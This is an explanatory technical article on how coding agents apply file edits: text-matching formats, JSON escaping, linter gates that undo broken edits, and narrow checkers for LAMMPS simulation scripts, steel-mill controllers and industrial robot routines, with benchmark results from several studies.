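Sweep's agent now strips those spaces from new code before inserting it, and edits Claude's earlier messages in the conversation to match. The failure rate fell from 13% to 8%. These figures are a before-and-after comparison from the company that sells the agent, but the mechanism is clear and the fix takes little effort. The rule also strips blank lines inside multi-line strings, though the editor would have done that anyway.

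*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, shows that agents differ in how much mismatch they tolerate when they search for the text to edit. OpenHands accepts only an exact, unique match. Pi tries again after standardising whitespace and Unicode characters. If stricter matching fails, Aider and Gemini CLI try fuzzy matching, which accepts similar text. If that also fails, Gemini CLI asks a model to repair the edit. Aider can also compare relative indentation, so that a block quoted at the wrong depth still matches.

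Ignoring trailing spaces is fairly safe, but fuzzy matching is riskier because `getmtime(path) < cutoff` and `getmtime(path) > cutoff` differ by one character and select opposite sets of files.

Text that matches twice causes a different problem. Suppose `clean.py` also has a function that empties a cache, with an identical `if` line. A tool that took the first match might add the `.log` test to the cache function and leave the intended function deleting everything. An exact matcher rejects the edit, so the model has to send another reply with more context.

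The file may also have changed since the model read it, perhaps because the user was editing it at the same time. A search block detects this only if the change touched the quoted text, and line hashes cover only the lines that an edit names. If the user has changed `30 * 86400` to `3 * 86400` elsewhere in the script, an edit to line 8 goes through under either format, although the script now deletes files after three days. Line hashes do catch most shifts in position. If someone inserts a line at the top of the script, line 8 now holds different text and its hash no longer matches. With a hash of two hexadecimal digits, about one changed line in 256 would have the same hash as before by chance.

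None of these refusals depends on what the code does. An edit that changes the last line from `clean("logs")` to `clean("invoices")` has one exact match in an unchanged file, so every format accepts it. Some agents also parse the edited file before saving it, but this edit would pass that check too. Format checks don't show whether code is safe, and they can prevent harm only when it would have come from putting correct code in the wrong place.

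### Code inside JSON

In many agents the model makes an edit by calling a tool, and the arguments take the form of JSON, a data format that puts every piece of text in double quotation marks. Any double quotation mark inside the code then needs a backslash before it, and every line break becomes `\n`. For Pi's editing tool, the change to the log script would look like this:

```json
{
  "path": "clean.py",
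  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "if os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:",
      "newText": "if name.endswith(\".log\") and os.path.getmtime(path) < cutoff:"
    }
  ]
}
```

When a model sends code as quoted text in a call, each quotation mark inside the code needs a backslash before it. If the model omits one, the parser treats that quotation mark as the end of the text and rejects the entire call. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) records this failure with a C program that contained `fopen("model.bin", "rb")`. The paper describes a repair that runs only after normal parsing fails. It finds the quotation mark that precedes the next expected field or a closing brace, treats it as the end of the text, and adds a backslash to every quotation mark before it in the text. The paper reports no success rate for the repair, which might end the text too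 early at a C array such as `{"a", "b"}`, where a quotation mark also precedes a closing brace.

Escaping does no harm when software does it. *QuoteBench* (2026) passed stored replies from six models through JSON in two ways. When a standard library function added the backslashes, every reply that had worked still worked. When the test pasted the reply between quotation marks without escaping it, GPT-5.5 fell from 56 of 56 tasks solved to 19, and the other five models lost between 52 and 64 percentage points.

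Models can also write line breaks incorrectly. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models write short Python scripts inside a tool call. Three of them wrote a backslash and an "n" where the script needed a real line break, so any script longer than one line failed with a syntax error. GPT-4o scored 55.0% with scripts and 81.9% with ordinary JSON calls that contained no code. Newer models can have the same fault. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had it, although GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, did not. A normaliser can't fix this by turning every `\n` into a line break, because some are correct as written, such as the one in `print("a\nb")`.

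The effort of writing JSON may also make the code itself worse. *GPT code editing benchmarks*, an early report from the open-source assistant Aider, found that GPT models wrote worse code when they had to return it through a JSON function call, and that they followed the format less reliably. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, reports a later Aider test with five runs per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 60.5% of the tasks when it wrote code in Markdown and 54.1% in JSON. DeepSeek-Coder V2 fell from 60.6% to 51.1%, but the May 2024 version of GPT-4o lost only 0.4 percentage points.

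Newer evidence suggests that the penalty has shrunk for some models. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing, but not on code. When asked for JSON or another structured format, all six open-weight models lost accuracy on average in the reasoning tasks, while three recent closed models lost little or nothing.

The cause of the loss matters because many services can enforce a format by blocking any next token that would break the grammar. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss in open-weight models to the request for a format (3.9 percentage points on average) rather than to enforcement (1.6 points). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the reverse in three models. The effect of the request ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7, while enforcement lowered scores by 1.2 points for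 Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The studies used different models, and results varied so widely within this one experiment that an average is a poor guide to any particular model.

Enforcing the format can also prevent correct edits from being rejected. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique`, to calls to Pi's editing tool. Pi rejected these calls, although the old and new text were correct in every case Ronacher inspected. In one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's edits failed this way. Older Claude models did not invent fields, and enforcing the format eliminated the problem.

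Ronacher guesses that the newer models trained with software like Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, which silently ignores unknown fields and so gives a model no reason to avoid them. These refusals were false alarms. Pi could also drop the extra fields, but some of them might carry meaning. For example, a model that adds `in_file` may have intended a different file.

### Bölük's experiment and a partial follow-up

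The best-known comparison of edit formats is Can Bölük's *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*. Bölük maintains a coding agent derived from Pi and had just designed line hashes for it. In February 2026, Bölük tested sixteen models, not the 15 in the title, with three editing tools: OpenAI's patch format, exact text replacement, and line hashes.

Each task began with a random file from React, a JavaScript library for web pages. A program introduced a small bug, for example by swapping an operator or removing an early return, and generated an English description of it. The agent could read, edit and write files, and Bölük compared the final file with the original. Each pairing of model and tool had three runs of 180 tasks, or 540 attempts.

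The patch format did worst for nearly every model. Grok 4 failed to produce a valid patch 50.7% of the time, and GLM-4.7 failed 46.2% of the time. Line hashes matched or beat text replacement for most models, and the weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with line hashes. With line hashes, Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer output tokens because it retried fewer failed edits.

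The bugs were small and the description often identified the function, so the tasks mostly measured whether a model could express an edit it already knew how to make. The jump from 6.7% to 68.3% therefore does not show a tenfold improvement in programming ability. The patch format is also OpenAI's own variant, which other companies' models may rarely have seen in training. Aider's older *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that patches helped that model. It scored only 20% on 89 refactoring tasks with search-and-replace blocks, and much higher with patches. Patches seem to be a bad default for an unfamiliar model, but they can still suit one that knows the format.

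Line hashes have a smaller advantage over text replacement, and it is less certain. In *Hashline vs Replace*, nwyin tested both on Python, TypeScript and Rust, with three models and twenty tasks per language. The table gives the share of tasks solved with text replacement, then with line hashes.

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% → 70% | 80% → 85% | 95% → 90% |
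| Qwen3.5-397B | 90% → 85% | 85% → 85% | 85% → 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% → 50% | 75% → 70% | 45% → 55% |

Line hashes did worse in Python with all three models, and neither format was clearly better in the other languages. Each task counts for five percentage points, and each model had one attempt per task, so even the largest gap, nineteen solved tasks against fourteen, could be chance. The figures for line hashes also came from earlier runs.

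nwyin suspects that feedback on type errors confounded Bölük's result. By this account, Bölük's setup reported such errors to the model after an edit and let it try again, which nwyin's did not. That help may not be equally useful with every tool. Only an experiment that switched the feedback off for each tool in turn could settle the point. nwyin did not test patches, so the follow-up leaves Bölük's largest finding untouched.

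It also cast doubt on whitespace-tolerant matching. nwyin's agent could ignore extra spaces at the ends of lines and standardise Unicode characters, but this feature never produced a match in 114 successful and 20 failed edits. About eleven of the failures quoted text that was not in the file at all, about eight included line numbers in the quotation, and one involved a trailing space. nwyin concludes that current models either copy a passage exactly or get it badly wrong.

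Sweep's experience is compatible with this. Its whitespace errors arose in long sessions with repeated edits, because the editor altered the file after the model had written it. By contrast, nwyin's agents made short, single attempts on files that nothing else was changing. Tolerating whitespace differences is useful where other software reformats the code, but otherwise seems to do little for current models.

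### From failed edits to unfinished tasks

A failed edit doesn't always ruin a task, because an agent can read the error message and try again. Zhang and colleagues measured both edits and finished tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. In their system, SWE-Edit, the main agent describes a change in plain English, and a sub-agent called the Editor, which sees only the file and that description, writes the search-and-replace blocks. Another sub-agent, the Viewer, reads files and passes on only the relevant parts.

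With GPT-5 as the main agent and GPT-5-mini as both the Viewer and the Editor, the share of edits without format errors rose from 93.4% to 96.9%, the share of solved issues rose from 69.9% to 72.0%, and the cost fell by 17.9%. Adding the Editor alone raised the cost by 10.1%, so the saving depended on the Viewer.

The edit success rate rose much more with other main agents, but the share of issues solved did not rise in proportion. On the first 100 issues, GLM-4.7's edit success rate went from 79.6% to 95.9%, while the share of issues it solved went from 63.3% to 64.9%. When Zhang and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-8B as the Editor, only 68.6% of edits succeeded, yet the system solved 68.5% of all issues. Most format errors apparently wasted time and money without preventing the agents from solving the issue.

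Comparisons of whole agents show similar results. An agent's harness, the software around the model, includes the edit format, the instructions, other tools and the handling of long conversations. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, tokens per solved task ranged from 28,000 in Goose to 1.1 million in OpenCode, a factor of about 40. Vats and Golev think longer conversation histories explain much of this difference, but differences in how the harnesses count tokens may also contribute.

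With 50 tasks, a difference of 8 points is only four tasks, so Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. No harness led consistently, but particular pairings of model and harness showed real effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses, apparently because it did not continue replies that reached the length limit.

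One of the three, mini-SWE-agent, has no editing tool or special edit format, so the model changes files with ordinary shell commands. Across four models and about 400 tasks each, its pass rate was on average within 0.2 points of Claude Code's, which has dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files. The harnesses differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the edit format, but the result makes a large effect on capable models unlikely. Shell commands do lack the checks that let an editing tool refuse an edit. A plain substitution with `sed`, a standard command for editing text, changes every matching line, so in a script with two identical `if` lines it would alter both without an error.

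## Rejecting edits that break a file's syntax

An edit can go in the right place and still break the file, for instance by dropping a bracket or a line that other code needs. Some agents therefore run a linter after every edit and undo the edit if the linter finds an error. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues built and tested the best-known check of this kind in *SWE-agent* (2024). Their agent, also called SWE-agent, gives a model a small set of commands for searching, reading and editing a software project.

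Rejecting edits that break a file's syntax addresses a common failure in earlier versions. The model would introduce a syntax error, such as a stray bracket or a wrongly indented line, and then repeatedly edit the same few lines without fixing the error.

### How the gate works

SWE-agent shows the model up to 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers. To make an edit, the model gives the first and last lines to replace and the new text. SWE-agent writes the change to the file, then runs Flake8, a Python linter, with only eight error codes enabled.

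| Code | What it reports | Example in the log script |
|---|---|---|
| F821 | a name that nothing defines | `time` without its import |
| F822 | an undefined name in `__all__`, a module's list of exported names | listing a function that doesn't exist |
| F831 | a repeated argument in a function definition | `def clean(folder, folder):` |
| E111 | indentation that is not a multiple of four | a line indented by ten spaces |
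| E112 | a missing indented block | a loop body level with its `for` |
| E113 | unexpected indentation | `import time` indented under `import os` |
| E999 | a syntax error | `def clean(folder)` without its colon |
| E902 | a file that Flake8 can't read | a file that no longer exists |

If Flake8 prints nothing, SWE-agent keeps the edit and shows the model the new lines in context. If Flake8 prints an error, SWE-agent restores the old version and prompts the model to try again.

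Some of these checks are stricter than Python's grammar, and E111 can reject code that works. The linter also checks the whole file, so an old error blocks every edit that leaves it in place. If `clean.py` had no `import time`, the model couldn't add the `.log` test to line 8 until it had added the import. Yang and colleagues checked that the projects in their benchmark started out well formed, but a user's half-finished script may not be.

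### One rejected edit

In one run, the model was working on pvlib, a Python library for modelling solar power systems. It rewrote part of the header of the function `basic_chain` and left out the line that declared the parameter `orientation_strategy`, which the function's body still used in two places. The edited file would have loaded normally and failed only when a program called the function. Flake8 reported both uses as undefined names, and SWE-agent undid the edit.

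The model then received a message with the two errors, the lines as they would have looked after the edit, and the original lines. During development, Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of this message. Without the errors, the model might misdiagnose its mistake, and without the edited lines, it more often sent the same edit again. The original lines were useful because the model otherwise had to find them further back in the conversation, where it sometimes mistook a rejected version for the current file.

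The gate forces the model to make some changes in a particular order, a drawback that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. To remove `orientation_strategy`, the model would have had to remove its uses in the body first and the parameter afterwards. It could not easily do both in one edit, because the function was too long to fit in the 100-line window.

For some changes, neither order works. Suppose the model is renaming `cutoff` to `limit` in the log script, where the name occurs on lines 5 and 8. Changing line 5 first leaves `cutoff` undefined on line 8, and changing line 8 first leaves `limit` undefined there. The gate rejects either edit, so the model has to replace lines 5 to 8 together or add a temporary line that defines one name in terms of the other.

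The linter's message also doesn't specify which repair the model should make. Suppose an edit to the log script accidentally removes line 5, which sets `cutoff` to thirty days ago. The gate rejects the edit because line 8 still uses `cutoff`. The model may next keep the definition, or it may remove the comparison with `cutoff` as well. Both versions pass the linter, but the second deletes every `.log` file in the folder, regardless of age.

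### A gain of nine tasks

Yang and colleagues measured the linter's effect by running the agent with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python projects. The complete agent solved 18.0% of the issues (54), and without the linter it solved 15.0% (45). Removing the edit command altogether, so that the model had to rewrite whole files or use shell tools such as `sed`, had a larger effect, reducing the share solved to 10.3% (31).

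A difference of nine tasks could be chance. If the two runs were independent samples of 300 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.030

or 3.0 percentage points, the same size as the difference itself.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because both versions attempted the same tasks. Yang and colleagues also ran the complete agent six times, and it scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. The score without the linter is well below that range.

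However, the six scores may have been closer together than usual. Each run solved about 54 of the 300 tasks, but the six runs together solved 98 different ones. In a typical pair of runs, the second solved about 18 tasks (6% of all 300) that the first had failed. If tasks vary independently, that much change implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points between runs. By this estimate, the single run without the linter was about two standard errors below the average of the six. The linter probably did help GPT-4 Turbo on these tasks, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

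The experiment also removed two features at once, since without the linter the agent neither undid bad edits nor reported them to the model. A milder design that kept the edit and added a warning would avoid the ordering problem and might have achieved much of the same gain.

### What happened after a failed edit

Failed edits were common even with the linter check. On the full SWE-bench of 2,294 tasks, the linter rejected at least one edit in 1,185 runs (51.7%). Those runs had a median of three rejected edits and a maximum of 33. Rejections were less common in successful runs, occurring in 113 of 286 (39.5%, although the paper gives 31.5%).

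When the model tried to edit a file, it had a 90.5% chance of eventually making an edit that the linter accepted. After one rejection, the chance of an accepted edit fell to 57.2%. Across all tasks, 810 series of rejected edits ended with an accepted edit, after an average of 2.2 rejections. Another 555 ended with the model taking some other action, after an average of 5.59 rejections.

Difficult edits are more likely to fail on the first attempt and on later ones, so the edits that remain after a first rejection are harder on average. The fall from 90.5% to 57.2% therefore doesn't prove that one failure made the next more likely. But rejections may have caused some of the later failures, since the model sometimes worked from the text of a rejected version.

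Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort 248 unsuccessful SWE-bench Lite runs by cause. It attributed 23.4% to a series of failed edits from which the agent never recovered, and 52.0% to a fix that was wrong or too narrow. These shares are approximate, because the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on only fifteen runs and agreed with 87% of them. The gate kept broken code out of the file, but it clearly still left many runs stuck because GPT-4 Turbo often couldn't produce a valid edit.

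### The JavaScript version

The gate was less successful in JavaScript. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-bench Multimodal*, collected issues, most of them with images, from JavaScript projects and replaced Flake8 with ESLint, the standard JavaScript linter. Each project chooses which of ESLint's hundreds of rules to enforce. Applying many of a project's rules made the agent substantially worse, so the gate checked mainly for basic syntax errors. Project rules often cover things like quotation marks and unused variables, and a gate that enforces them rejects working code over its style.

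The table compares this version with the original SWE-agent, which lints only Python files. The development tasks are 50 issues the researchers used to choose settings, and the test set has 517 other issues.

| Model | Tasks | Without ESLint | With ESLint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | development | 18% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | development | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | test | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | test | 12.2% | 12.0% |

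The gains on the development tasks were three issues for GPT-4o and five for Claude, and they disappeared on the larger test set. The researchers had adjusted the agent while watching its results on some of the development tasks, which tends to inflate scores there. GPT-4o's loss on the test set is about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent, so it is weak evidence that the gate did harm.

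JavaScript is also harder to check reliably. The language has changed a great deal, and many projects mix it with TypeScript, which adds types, or JSX, which allows HTML-like markup inside the code. A parser that predates the expression `user?.name` reports a syntax error even though the code is valid. Yang and colleagues met this problem in two other systems. They turned off the syntax filter in Agentless, which generates several candidate fixes and discards those that don't parse, because it would have thrown away many valid ones. They found that Aider's checks also rejected valid code, and they left Aider out of the comparison.

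A false alarm of this kind is especially harmful when the check undoes edits, because the parser rejects the same correct code every time the model sends it. The model can make progress only by finding another way to write the code.

### Fewer broken edits in newer models

By 2026, broken edits explained very few failures among strong models. For *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), Jiang, Huang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed. Three of the researchers examined the failures and labelled each one with the earliest mistake that decided the outcome.

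| Where the attempt went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29.2% |
| Finding every place that needed a change | 17 | 7.0% |
| Working out the fix | 90 | 37.0% |
| Using tools or tracking the state of the file | 4 | 1.6% |
| Satisfying the benchmark's tests | 61 | 25.1% |

The models worked in mini-SWE-agent, so no linter screened their edits. Even if one had prevented all four failures in the tool category, the success rate would have risen only from 73.0% to 73.4%.

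The 1.6% is not directly comparable with the 23.4% from 2024, because the tasks, editing tools and labelling method all differed. Jiang and colleagues also did not count errors that the model later corrected. They saw models get around problems with editing tools by trying again or by making the change with a short Python script, which took time but doesn't appear in the table. Even so, the difference is large, and it is consistent with the absence of syntax errors in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*. All the tasks were in Python, and Jiang and colleagues caution that languages with a separate compilation step, such as Java and C++, may produce more of these mechanical failures.

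A syntax check would not have caught the tool failure they describe in detail. GPT-5 was fixing a function that divides data into bins in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. It correctly decided to sort the bin centres and wrote a `sed` command to add the line. Its pattern did not match the file, so `sed` changed nothing but still reported success. When the tests failed again, GPT-5 concluded that its idea was wrong and switched to a worse fix. The unchanged file was valid Python and would have passed a linter's syntax check. An editing tool that rejects search text it can't find would have exposed the mistake, and so would displaying the file after each edit, as SWE-agent does.

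In their 2024 documentation, Princeton NLP's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, SWE-agent's developers list the linter among the features they found immensely helpful. SWE-agent still offers a lint check on edits as one of its tools, but the same team's smaller mini-SWE-agent has none. On SWE-agent's page for the mini version, the developers explain that models have become more capable and no longer need many of the special tools. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite with a plain shell and 18.0% with SWE-agent's full set of commands. By contrast, in Liu and Han's comparison of newer models, mini-SWE-agent performed almost as well as Claude Code.

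Agents also tend to run their code soon after editing it, so Python reports any syntax error even without a gate. A gate is more useful when nothing will run the file for a while. For example, if an agent breaks a nightly backup script, the error may go unnoticed until someone needs the backup, whereas a gate would have kept the working version in place. Weaker models may still benefit too, as GPT-4 Turbo probably did. In either case, the gate would work better if it ignored errors already in the file and let the model finish a change that takes several edits before checking it.

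## Checkers built for one kind of program

SWE-agent's linter applies the same eight rules to every Python file, so it can't detect that the log script lacks a test for `.log`. A developer whose product writes only log-cleaning scripts could add a rule that every call to `os.remove` must sit inside an `if` whose condition contains `name.endswith(".log")`. The rule is easy to check on a syntax tree, and it would have stopped the script from deleting the user's notes and settings. In other products, it would flag correct code. Researchers have built narrow checkers of this kind for scientific simulations, a steel mill and factory robots.

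### Scripts for a molecular dynamics simulator

LAMMPS is a widely used program that simulates how atoms move. Users control it with scripts in its own small language, whose commands set things such as the units, the boundaries and the forces between atoms. Models are trained on far less of this language than of Python, and a Python linter can't check it.

A team at Purdue University wrote *LAMMPS-AST*, a checker for LAMMPS scripts. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows two static steps. The function `sanitize` normalises the script, then `parse_to_AST` builds a syntax tree and can return a list of errors.

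Normalisation comes first because LAMMPS users can write the same simulation in many ways, for example with comments, commands split over several lines, or variables defined by formulas. The normaliser rewrites the script into one canonical form. A malformed formula can stop a script at this stage.

The parser then compares each command with a grammar of the LAMMPS language. Suppose a projectile needs a speed of 2 km/s, and a model writes one of these lines:

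```
velocity projectile add 0 0 20
velocity projectile set 0 0 2000 sum yes units box
```

The `add` line looks natural, and several models wrote commands like it, but LAMMPS has no such option, so a parser can reject it. The `set` line is valid, but it would make the projectile fly a hundred times too fast. In the unit system these scripts use, LAMMPS measures speed in ångströms per picosecond, and 2 km/s is 20 ångströms per picosecond. To catch this error, a checker would need the unit conversion and the intended speed from the user's request.

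The third stage runs the script in LAMMPS for only ten simulation steps, so it is no longer a static check. This trial run uses very little computing time and finds faults that a grammar doesn't cover, such as a force model that doesn't match its data file. But the limit applies only to simulation steps, and a script can use LAMMPS's `shell` command to delete files before the first step. The trial run therefore needs a sandbox, whereas a parser whose grammar omits `shell` can reject the command without running anything.

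If the trial run fails, the pipeline replaces the force commands with a placeholder that computes no forces and runs the script again. If the second run succeeds, only the force commands contain faults that stop the script from running.

### What the three stages caught

The Purdue team had each of eight models write ten scripts for each of three tasks, 240 scripts in all. The easiest task was to hold a small aluminium crystal at a steady temperature and pressure. Another was to melt nickel by heating it at a fixed rate. The hardest was to fire a block of niobium at a larger one. The table sorts each model's 30 scripts by where they failed.

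| Model | Normaliser | Parser | Trial run | Ran, but wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| o3 | 1 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| All | 7 | 40 | 95 | 16 | 82 |

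Experts judged the last two columns by hand for the five older models. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the team used automatic criteria, which are less reliable because there are many ways to write a correct script.

The trial run stopped 95 scripts, twice as many as the two static stages together. The placeholder alone made 39 of them run, and 23 of those were otherwise correct. The most common mistake was to write `eam` for the force model where the data file needed `eam/alloy`. Both are real options, so the grammar accepts either, but a static rule could still find the mismatch by checking the data file's format.

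GPT-5.4's failures also look preventable. It routinely placed the `run_style` command before the simulation box existed, which LAMMPS doesn't allow, and of its 24 scripts that parsed, 16 failed the trial run. A rule about command order would catch this mistake from the text alone.

Of the 98 scripts that passed all three stages as written, 82 were correct, but the proportion varied widely between tasks. It was 58 of 61 for aluminium, 23 of 26 for nickel, and only 1 of 11 for the niobium impact.

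The checks caught 86% of the bad scripts on the aluminium task (19 of 22) and 87% on the impact task (69 of 79). But almost every script on the impact task was bad, so the 10 bad scripts that the checks missed outnumbered the single good one. A script that passed the checks was likely to be good only where the models usually got the physics right.

These recall figures count every rejected script as bad, an assumption that favours the parser. Its grammar doesn't cover the whole LAMMPS language, so it may have rejected some valid commands. The counts don't show how often this happened, because rejected scripts weren't tested further.

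Most errors in the impact scripts were in geometry and units. Models miscalculated the 1.5 nm gap between the blocks, turned the system the wrong way round, or left the target out of the simulation box. One later script, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplied its lengths by the niobium lattice spacing one time too many. It passed every automated stage, even though the error made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in every direction.

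Sonnet wrote that script in a small follow-up, where the Purdue team gave two models the checker as a tool and a guide to common errors. Each model wrote one script per task, and five of the six were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the impact task, which it had failed in all ten attempts without the tool. The checker's error messages can't explain much of this, because most first drafts passed the check and the models made few repairs. The guide may have helped, and so may the longer working time, in which the models used roughly ten times as many tokens. With only six scripts, the results could also be due to chance.

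### Rules for a steel mill

A hot-rolling mill flattens a slab of steel by passing it repeatedly between rollers. Before each pass, a controller chooses how much to reduce the slab's height, how long to wait and how fast to roll. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), Gemini models wrote such controllers as short Python functions and improved them with feedback from a simulator. Every controller takes the same inputs and returns the same three numbers, so an audit can test for faults that a general linter has no rule for.

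The audit begins with 29 checks on the syntax tree, in eight categories:

| Category | Checks | Faults it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4 | wrong function signature, missing return, global state |
| Security | 6 | imports, `exec` or `eval`, file access, Python's internal attributes |
| Action mask | 3 | ignoring the list of reductions the mill allows, no fallback |
| Output limits | 3 | a height reduction outside 0–500, a wait outside 1–120 or a speed outside 1–6 |
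| Division | 2 | unguarded division, risk of infinite or undefined values |
| Inputs | 4 | ignoring important readings such as the rolling force |
| Return paths | 3 | branches that return nothing or the wrong number of values |
| Control logic | 4 | ignoring the slab's thickness, constant outputs |

The height reduction is in tenths of a millimetre, so 500 means 50 mm. The action mask is a list with one entry for each possible reduction, showing whether the mill's limits allow it at that moment.

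Two of these faults appear in the following invented lines:

```python
remaining = thickness - target_thickness
share = 20 / remaining
wait = 5 + 0.3 * (temperature - target_temperature)
```

The division check looks for divisors that the code doesn't guard against being zero. Here `remaining` is zero when the slab has exactly reached its target, so the controller would crash at that point. Writing `20 / max(remaining, 0.1)` prevents the crash.

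A second static layer, interval analysis, checks the output limits by using the known range of every input to work out the range of every result. The slab's temperature lies between 800 and 1,523 kelvin and the target between 1,073 and 1,273. The slab's temperature minus the target therefore lies between 800 − 1,273 = −473 and 1,523 − 1,073 = 450. Multiplying by 0.3 and adding 5 gives a wait between −136.9 and 140, so the analysis can't confirm that the wait stays within the permitted 1 to 120. If the model wraps the formula in `np.clip(..., 1, 120)`, which forces the result into that range, the analysis can confirm the limits for every input.

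Interval analysis tends to raise false alarms because it treats inputs as independent. With thicknesses of 5 to 110 mm and targets of 5 to 15 mm, it gives `remaining` a range of −10 to 105. A negative value would mean the slab was already thinner than its target and therefore scrap, but the analysis still warns about a formula that goes wrong only for negative values.

Siboni and colleagues ran the search 52 times, but their published violation rates cover only 174 controllers, 18 from the best of those runs and 156 from a separate campaign. Of these controllers, 45% contained an unguarded division, and for 55% the interval analysis could not confirm that the height reduction stayed within its limits. These findings were all warnings, and no controller had an error that the audit rates as serious. From the seventh round of the best run onwards, only one controller had an explicit fallback.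 For the full set of 52 runs, the paper reports only that some controllers stored data on the function itself or used Python's internal attributes, and it does not give a count.

Warnings were also a poor guide to quality. Controllers with higher scores had slightly more of them.

### Proofs of safety and a controller that stalls

For the steel mill, unlike the log script, engineers have already settled most of the outside facts that determine whether an action does harm, so they can write harm as an inequality. A pass must not exceed the mill's limit for one pass or make the slab thinner than its target, since the slab can't be made thicker again. The audit contains 11 such domain rules. For the three most important, Siboni and colleagues report that the theorem prover Z3 produced a proof covering all valid inputs and all 174 controllers.

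The proofs show only that any reduction the action mask allows is safe, which follows almost directly from how the simulator builds the mask. The audit separately tests whether a controller always chooses an allowed reduction, but it does this by running the controller on 207 inputs, so this test is not a static check.

The best controller passed every safety rule but could still get stuck. When the target is 5 mm, it requests a 2.0 mm reduction for a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab. The simulator ignores passes of less than 1 mm, so the slab's thickness doesn't change and the controller can keep making the same request. None of the 11 rules required progress. Siboni and colleagues propose a rule that would require the controller to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm of reduction remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass.

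Running the audit tool on all 174 controllers exposed five defects in the tool, which the researchers fixed before publishing their results. The tool had wrongly flagged 22 controllers because its test masks differed from the simulator's. A more serious defect produced false proofs that 63 controllers followed a rule requiring a larger reduction for a thicker slab. These included the best controller, which breaks the rule between 7.00 and 7.05 mm. For another rule, the tool had compared a formula with itself, so every controller passed.

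### Comparing an edit with the request

The checker in the robot study gets most of its information from the old version of the program. For *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) worked with AKE Technologies, a German firm that builds production lines and often adapts robot routines from earlier projects. The routines are written in RAPID, the language of the robot maker ABB. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to make three kinds of change: replace an argument such as the speed, add an intermediate movement at an offset from a position, or reverse a whole routine.

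Their validator uses text patterns to extract each instruction's position, speed, tool and other arguments from the original routine and the model's version, then compares the two. If the request was to change the speed, the new speed must appear where it should, and every other argument and the number of instructions must stay the same. The validator also enforces the firm's conventions, for example on names and on how a robot leaves its home position.

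The model produced ten answers for each of 1,720 routines. These are the results with English prompts:

| Change | At least one answer passed | All ten passed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an argument | 99.36% | 74.13% |
| Add an offset | 91.97% | 39.88% |
| Reverse the routine | 83.72% | 52.85% |

Fares and Herbold call the middle column accuracy, but a programmer who took the first answer would do worse. The figure is higher only because the validator can discard bad answers until one passes. Passing the validator is also the only test of whether an answer is good, so any mistake the validator misses counts as a success.

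The checker seems to miss at least one kind of mistake. The published list of faults it detects includes offsets at the wrong position or with the wrong function, but not offsets of the wrong size. In the paper's example, the request is for an offset of 200 and the answer uses 100. This is probably a slip in preparing the example, but no check on the list would have caught it.

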